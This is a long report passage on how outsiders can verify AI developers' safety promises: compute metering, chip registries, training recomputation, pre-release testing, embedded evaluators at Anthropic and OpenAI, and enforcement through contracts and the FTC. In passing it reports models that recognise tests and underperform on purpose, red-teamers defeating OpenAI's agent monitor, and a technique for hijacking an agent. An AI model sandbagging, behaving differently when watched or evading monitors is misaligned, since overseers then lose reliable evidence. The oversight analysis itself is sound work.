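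Faster power measurements might help distinguish training from answering users' requests. Training repeats the same step, which gives its power use a regular rhythm that answering requests does not have. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second. An ordinary billing meter is far too slow to detect the rhythm. Smoothing out power fluctuations near the rhythm's frequency would hide the training.

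### Checking more than the developer's word

Much of the later work on checking compute builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper proposes that chips occasionally save a trace of what they are doing, that developers keep records to explain those traces, and that governments track who owns each chip. It presents this as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished system.

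*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into three tasks, a division that is also useful for companies. An inspector has to establish whether a developer's declared training runs took place as described, whether its known data centres were used for anything else, and whether it has chips that nobody else knows about. No method available today does all three well.

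A developer's own compute report provides no independent verification. It costs almost nothing and need only reveal a total, so any developer could provide one now. It is useful mainly because it commits the company to a figure that a supplier, an inspector or an employee could later contradict.

### Confirmation by the cloud provider

If the developer rents its chips, the provider can estimate the compute used by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours billed and the utilization. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers do this for large customers and report the totals twice a year to the government or to accredited auditors. Where a provider cannot measure utilization, it would assume a standard value or infer one from power use.

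This would show how much computing a customer could have done with that provider. It would not directly show what the computing was for, but large training runs are fairly easy to recognize because they keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between the chips and little to or from the internet. A customer could disguise this pattern, but probably only by slowing its training.

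Customers can also divide their work among providers. If four providers shared the example run equally, each would see about 7,300 chips and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a threshold of 10^26. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The check reveals few new secrets, because the provider already has the records. But several cloud providers also develop frontier models, so the report should go to an auditor and not to other signatories, who need only the total. Providers could start quickly with the data they have, but Avellar and Grunewald propose such audits for export controls, and none yet exist for that purpose.

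### Registries and inspections

Cloud records don't cover chips that a developer owns. For those, an inspector needs a list of who has which chips and a way to check the list. Shavit thought such a list feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Each chip would have a serial number, and its owner would report any sale or loss.

An inspector would not have to examine every chip. In Shavit's design, chips save snapshots of the model weights in their memory at random times, on average once every ten days. A chip that has been training for a month therefore has about a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot. If a hidden run uses a fraction q of a developer's chips, an inspector who examines s chips at random finds evidence of it with a probability of about:

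1 − (1 − 0.95q)^s

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses 29,000 of them. An inspector who examines eight chips has a 92% chance of finding a snapshot. If the developer has a million chips instead, the inspector needs to examine 83 for a 90% chance. Using fewer chips over a longer period would hardly help the developer, because inspectors would visit several times before the run ended.

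Today's chips do not save such snapshots, so an inspector can confirm that chips are where their owner says they are but can learn little about what they have been used for. Even the location check can fail. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works.

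Other proposed checks are cheaper. An authority could choose serial numbers at random and require the owner to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. It could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal from a known server. Engineers have built a basic version of this location check for the H100, although an owner could manipulate the response times.

These checks reveal the size and location of a developer's computing hardware but not its models or data. Inspections are an established practice, but a complete registry is only a proposal. Building one would also require tracing the many chips that companies had already bought.

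### Recomputing part of a training run

An inspector can check what the chips did by repeating parts of the training. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the training settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). It first gives the inspector only a hash of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Later, the inspector picks some segments at random and reruns the training in each from one checkpoint to the next. If the transcript is genuine, the result should closely match the saved checkpoint, though not exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

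If a developer has faked 5% of the segments, an inspector who repeats 45 randomly chosen segments has about a 90% chance of picking at least one fake. If the example run has 1,000 segments, this takes 4.5% of the original compute, or about 1,300 chips for 100 days. With 10,000 segments, about 130 chips would be enough, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

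The calculation assumes that an inspector who repeats a fake segment will detect it. Researchers have found ways to fool early versions of the test, and Shavit knew of no version that was provably secure. A developer could also report one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that an inspector can reproduce. Newcomers that build on an open model could not comply, so they would need an exception that required them to declare that model.

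If the method works, it confirms the number of parameters and tokens, and therefore the compute, of a declared run. It cannot show that the developer did no other training. It also exposes more valuable secrets than any other method here: the data, the settings and the model. Shavit therefore suggests repeating the training on a "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked and disconnected from outside networks. The inspector would learn only the result. Nobody yet uses this system to check frontier training.

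### Devices in and around the chips

Hardware could do some of this work automatically. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three are technical:

- Security features built into chips could issue signed certificates of which code and data they ran.
- Network taps, separate devices that record data passing between chips, could compare this traffic with what the developer declared.
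- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity.

Features built into chips would give the clearest view of compute use, but the chips' owner has unlimited time to attack them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure chips would cost $120 billion, based on four million H100s at $30,000 each.

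Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, sets out the best-known proposal of this kind, called flexHEGs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses components including a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure, which manufacturers could build into new hardware or add to existing machines. Such a device could examine confidential data and report only whether the developer was following the rules. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects chips.

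*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a simpler device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record the traffic for later checks. The paper does not address chips that the developer has kept secret.

The inspector would use sensors to compare the chips' measured activity with the declared computation. At 40% utilization, the declared run in the example accounts for 70 million chip-hours. If meters show 100 million active chip-hours, the other 30 million need an explanation, because they would be enough for another 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

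The developer may also be more efficient than it admits. At 50% utilization, the declared run would have needed only 56 million chip-hours. Even if the meters showed exactly 70 million, the developer could have used the other 14 million for an undeclared run a quarter of the size. These sensors are therefore better at detecting large violations than small ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different use of sensors. He recorded one chip's electric current during permitted work, then looked for later readings that did not resemble the recording. The method caught almost all hidden training, including training disguised in several ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the detector can miss hidden training later. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a laboratory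 test on a tiny model, and the method is not a working system.

Baker and colleagues base their other three layers on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Companies could introduce the first two now, because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many employees would have to know about a violation and whether those employees would stay silent. A start-up with a small, loyal staff may keep a secret more easily than a company with thousands of employees.

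*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. An agreement made soon would have to rely mainly on cloud records, inspections and staff who are free to speak.

### What compute figures miss

Even an accurate report measures only part of what makes a model capable. The formula of six operations per parameter per token describes pre-training. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeded. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the example model generated 20 trillion tokens of attempts, that would add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16%, not counting the compute used to train on them.

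Much of this work looks like answering customers' questions, so a cloud provider may not recognize it as training. It is also harder to check from a transcript, because the model creates much of the data during training, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance.

Distillation is another gap, and it matters especially for newcomers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. The developer's report would include the compute used to train its own model but not the compute used to train the stronger one.

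A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute for inference, which means running the model after training. For example, it can let the model work on a problem for longer or run many copies at once. Training compute figures do not include this use. The July attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so an accurate training report would not have revealed it.

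Finally, many small runs can add up to significant progress. Together, ten experiments of 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as the example run, but none would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Shavit accepts that his system would not catch small-scale training or the further training of existing models.

Signatories could close some of these gaps by reporting all their chip-hours, divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. This would make small runs harder to hide, though someone would have to check the categories. It would not detect distillation or show how capable the resulting models were, and it would reveal more about each company's research priorities to rivals.

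### Whether renting makes a developer easier to check

With the methods that work today, a newcomer that rents its chips is easier to check than an incumbent that owns them, because the newcomer's provider keeps independent records. An owner keeps its own records, so an outsider has to inspect the site or install equipment there to verify them. The same is true of a large cloud company that trains its own models, because it is both the customer and the provider.

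Scale makes the difference larger. If a start-up rents 30,000 chips, a hidden run like the one in the example would take up nearly all of them, leaving almost nothing for its declared work. If an incumbent has a million chips, the same run would use only about 3% of them.

This advantage depends on how the newcomer obtains its chips. Microsoft owns its data centres, so checking its compute poses the same problems as checking an incumbent's. A start-up can spread its work over several providers or rent from one abroad that refuses to share its records. A provider that has invested in the start-up may also be reluctant to report a violation.

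Compute records are most useful against a newcomer that tries to catch up through a large training run, and much less useful against one that distils a leader's model or builds on an open model, which may allow considerable progress with few chips.

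## Verifying safety through testing and embedded evaluators

A newcomer that distils a rival's model or builds on an open one may have little compute to report, but outsiders can still test the resulting model. Before relying on such tests, other developers would want to know whether the newcomer ran them, whether the results are sound, and whether the newcomer acted on them.

Whether a developer tested its model, whether the results are right, and whether it acted on them each need a separate check. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A dated report with detailed results is decent evidence that it tested the model. To find out whether the results are right, an outsider has to repeat some of the tests or study how the developer ran them. Even a sound result doesn't show whether the developer then added safeguards or released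 the model anyway because a rival was about to launch.

### How a pre-release test works

Outside testers usually need more access to a model than an ordinary customer has, because the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests also hide what it could do without them. Testers learn more from a version with the safeguards switched off, from the model's written reasoning, and from staff who will answer questions about its training.

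They then choose tests that suit the danger. Many early evaluations sent a model questions as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Such tests reveal little about an agent that can work for hours with software tools.

The hardest step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Testers may give it better tools and instructions, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try again. If a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably conclude that it can't do the task. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. A success proves the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester ran out of time. A developer that rushes testing can therefore get reassuring results without faking them.

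Finally, the testers write a report and the developer decides what to do. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so the testers should state in the report which version they had, how long they had it, and what they could not examine.

A model that recognises a test may also behave well because of it, or do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. METR generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Testers can look for signs of the problem in a model's reasoning, its training records and its behaviour in ordinary use, but they need access to much more than the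 model itself.

### What the government institutes can do

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models before and after release. The agreements are memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with developers on a similar basis. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI.

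These institutes can find security flaws that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the release. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker, but on further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those defences in about half of its attempts. An attacker could have used this method to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites.

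Neither institute can use these agreements to delay a release. They can warn the company, which then decides whether to proceed. The agreements are voluntary and cover only developers that have signed one, so a newcomer would have to ask for testing, and the institute would need staff to do it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI in research. This assessment went well beyond testing one model before release. METR interviewed staff and had data on training and compute, as well as results from unreleased models.

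METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic itself had published a lower figure, 1.7 times the earlier rate, with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

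METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Rivals who had only the public documents would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving, and they could not have discovered the error by testing its released models.

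Even eleven weeks of unusually deep access left the main estimate very uncertain. METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. The benchmark index behind the estimate consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder work. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

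This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's promises to delay apply to models that seem to have doubled the rate of AI progress, among others. METR's central estimate is almost exactly a doubling, but its range extends well to either side. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic therefore still decides whether its commitment has taken effect, though METR can supply evidence.

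The public cannot easily check METR's work either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That fear is reasonable if the aim is to slow a race, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment.

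### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to see more than visiting testers, and sooner. Anthropic compares them to bank supervisors. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer could follow a model through training and internal use, and see whether managers acted on a warning. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have recognised the warning signs that managers missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

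On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

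Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the matter is important enough. The six evaluators are bound by confidentiality agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

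METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

OpenAI has divided the assessment work among four organizations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. ITPro notes that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

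| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Team | Six people | Not established | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Much as between colleagues | Not established | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
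| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI will not confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is best placed to collect.

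Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

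### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators gain little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said he was told only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote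 in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October. They said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and declined to discuss details because they generally keep employment matters private (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

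Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between these accounts. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so so far, and METR was one of the four assessors it signed with in November.

But the three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will tend to avoid all such conversations. A list of pre-approved contacts like the one in Apollo's terms partly solves this, because the people on it know they may talk. But the list also lets the company choose which employees evaluators can most easily hear from.

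### Who pays, who appoints and who may publish

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, or donations from employees of frontier developers. METR says a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The companies do give it large amounts of free tokens to use their models. METR still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could end that access.

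Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with this. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty may do excellent work, but a damaging report about Anthropic could harm Accenture's business.

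Both developers choose their own evaluators, which is the weakest point in the comparison with banks. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot replace an examiner it finds too strict. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect.

The companies also negotiate what their evaluators may publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Amodei had already called for publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Anthropic said Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October,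 and the terms it announced a week later were much more generous.

Public pressure may have influenced the outcome, since Reuters published its account just before Anthropic's announcement. METR had also proposed the day before that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. If pressure did help, weaker terms could return when attention fades.

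### What follows a bad finding

In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. The updated review anticipated changes to the public report, and METR promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinion. If the review prompted those changes, that is a good result for a voluntary process, but the changes were to a document, and METR could not have made Anthropic hold back a model.

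Companies have a stronger reason to act on flaws that could hurt them. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research reported on a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI would want to fix these even without a safety agreement, because a rogue agent could damage the company. It has much less reason to welcome a finding that would force it to delay a profitable model.

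A company can also leave before there is a finding. Any developer taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. A developer that stayed to the end couldn't suppress the report, but one that expected a bad result could have left early. Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release and that outside testing is now standard too. He objects that a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act.

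Reviews can also arrive late. METR's review of the February report appeared on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. In the models of AI races, a delay of that length can give a developer that breaks its promise a lead that others cannot overcome. Embedded evaluators should notice problems sooner, but rivals benefit only if the evaluators are allowed to warn them before a full report is ready.

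### Whether a small newcomer could afford it

The fee may not be the main obstacle for a start-up, since METR charges nothing for its assessments. Even if the start-up had to pay, the cost would be modest for the industry. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, a team of six costs $3 million. That would buy 100 H100s at the $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues assume, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

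The work inside the company is a heavier burden. Someone has to prepare records, explain the systems, answer questions and check drafts for secrets. If this occupies two people full time, that is 4% of the staff at a start-up with 50 employees but only 0.04% at a company with 5,000. A start-up's main asset may be a single research idea, and it would have to show that idea to evaluators who might later work inside a rival. Anthropic keeps its architecture from evaluators for this reason, and a start-up could reasonably insist on the same.

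A small company is easier to examine thoroughly. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). At a start-up with 50 employees and one important model, six people could talk to everyone and follow every large training run, and a smaller team would probably be enough. The start-up might resent being scrutinized more closely than the incumbents, but its promises would be easier to believe.

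Finding the evaluators is harder than funding them, because the developers also want to hire people who can find flaws in frontier models. Putting six evaluators in each of the twelve companies on METR's list of published safety policies would take 72 people and, at the same assumed cost, $36 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which would pay for almost two years of this if it did nothing else. A ban on evaluators working at two laboratories at once, which is under discussion in the autumn negotiations, would make the shortage of evaluators worse.

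Relying on a few organisations also means that one mistake can affect several developers. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI at the same time, so it holds both companies' secrets, and an error in its methods could mislead the public about both. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information.

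So far, outside evaluators have focused mainly on the leading developers. Every model evaluation that METR's *Featured Research* lists as a partnership is of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team without the developers' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models. xAI has given METR access and tokens, but none of its models is on the list. Evaluators have good reason to begin with the most capable models, but a newcomer may then reach the frontier before any outsider has examined how it trains and guards its models. If an agreement required an outside assessment by that point, the newcomer would need to apply well in advance, and a shortage of evaluators could delay it even if it had done everything asked of it.

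## What can hold a company to a voluntary promise

A promise is enforceable if some person or body has the power to make the promiser worse off for breaking it, and a reason to use that power. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a promise may be able to publish the finding, but any penalty depends on someone else. For example, OpenAI reportedly never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised, and no court or regulator is known to have penalised the company for this.

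Five means of enforcement work only if the company has made a promise, so a newcomer can avoid them all by promising nothing. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors.

| Means | Who can act | What they must show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | A definite promise, made in return for something, and a breach | Compensation, sometimes a court order |
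| Consumer-protection law | The FTC and state attorneys general | A claim likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, with years of reporting; sometimes money |
| Securities law | Investors and the SEC | A misleading statement that mattered to investors | Compensation or fines |
| Company law | Shareholders, occasionally a state attorney general | Directors acted in bad faith or disregarded the company's stated purpose | Compensation to the company, or a court order |
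| Industry body | The other members | A breach of the body's own rules | A bad rating or expulsion |

### Contracts

A public pledge is not normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. If two developers exchange definite promises, they have a contract, and each can sue the other for breaking it, provided antitrust law allows the agreement.

A developer would find it difficult to win a lawsuit over a broken safety agreement. A court usually awards enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. If one developer secretly trained a model beyond an agreed limit, its rival would have to prove how much business it lost as a result. The public, who bore the danger, would normally have no claim. The developers could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce such terms only if the sum is a reasonable estimate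 of the loss and not a punishment, so they might refuse to enforce a ruinous fine for secret training. A court could instead order the developer to stop, if the rival found out before the training was over.

Contracts with investors, suppliers and evaluators can work faster, because the other side can respond to a breach without going to court. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion in four equal instalments and must pass an outside assessment before receiving each of the last three. If it refuses the first assessment, it loses the remaining $1.5 billion. A cloud provider could reserve the right to suspend service, and an evaluator could reserve the right to publish its findings. Such terms suit newcomers particularly well, since most need outside money and rented chips.

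But the parties to a contract can agree to ignore it. An investor who expects a large profit from an early release will probably waive the assessment. Other developers could rely on the term more if the contract let someone with no stake in the start-up, such as a safety non-profit, enforce it and block changes.

### Whether the FTC could enforce the Accord

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. "Material" means likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

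Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, has argued that the agency could use this power to enforce the White House Accord. Companies were free not to sign, but a company that publicly promises to do something and then doesn't may have deceived its customers. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* had already applied this argument to the White House pledges of 2023, which senior officials of each company had publicly affirmed, and noted that the states have nearly identical powers.

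Critics reply that the Accord promises too little. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, says that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or consequences. But near the end, the signatories also say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The same article reproduces a post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology. The FTC could cite both statements as evidence that the companies made a promise and wanted the public to rely on it.

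The FTC would still have to prove a breach. The Accord calls for "robust" controls, and a company with poor monitoring could say it had believed its monitoring was robust. It would be easier to prove that a company had no outside auditor. The signatories agreed on 3 December to hire one by the end of the year, so a company that had none in January but told customers it was complying would be an obvious target for the FTC.

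A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Deception law punishes companies for saying one thing while doing another, so it generally doesn't apply to a company that announces a change before acting on it. Anthropic, for instance, announced in February that it was dropping its pledge to pause. Advance notice protects customers, who can go elsewhere, but not a rival that has already slowed down in reliance on the promise.

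### What an FTC order costs

Under Section 5, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which binds them for years and allows the FTC to seek penalties if they break it.

FTC consent orders forbid the deceptive conduct, and often related conduct, and require the company to keep records and report on its compliance, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome And Unfair* (2026). Many now also require several years of monitoring by an outside party. Orders from the agency itself last 20 years, and those from a federal court are permanent. Kelley Drye, a law firm that defends companies against the FTC, says compliance often costs tens of millions of dollars over the life of an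 order. The firm counted at least 21 actions between January 2018 and May 2025, about three a year, against companies or people already under an order.

The sums vary widely. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring three companies to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI-powered marketing service. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* reports other settlements of tens of millions of dollars, some above $100 million, and says executives can be personally liable. Some of those cases involved unauthorised charges or services that customers paid for but could not use. But when a developer skips a promised audit, a customer whose chatbot worked as advertised has no obvious loss to recover.

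Companies pay more for repeat offenses. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 that carried no fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken the order. That was only about a month of its revenue, and it came seven years after the order, while a race between AI developers could be over much sooner.

For a frontier developer, the monitoring in an FTC order may matter more than any money it has to pay. The order would turn a vague pledge into specific duties, with an outsider checking compliance and penalties for a breach. The same order would cost a start-up far more relative to its income. But the FTC would struggle to bring a case against a start-up that has sold nothing, because such a company has no customers to mislead.

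### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The day after the companies signed the Accord, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating both developers. According to AI Central, the investigation had been under way for weeks, so the FTC did not open it to enforce the Accord.

On 15 October, Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The agency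 also plans to question top executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies said about their safeguards with what happened.

At the end of October, the FTC still seemed to be gathering evidence. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expected the agency to compel testimony and documents. It is unclear whether the FTC has brought charges since. Any charges would not have to rest on a broken promise, because Section 5 also forbids unfair practices. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that consumer-protection liability extends to the actions of a company's autonomous agents.

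It is unclear how aggressively the FTC will pursue companies that break safety promises. The White House's AI Action Plan aims to limit legal theories that could hold back AI while preserving the agency's power to police deceptive claims, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A case over a broken safety pledge could fall within that power. But in December 2025 the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* notes that the FTC rarely cancels an order unless the company asks.

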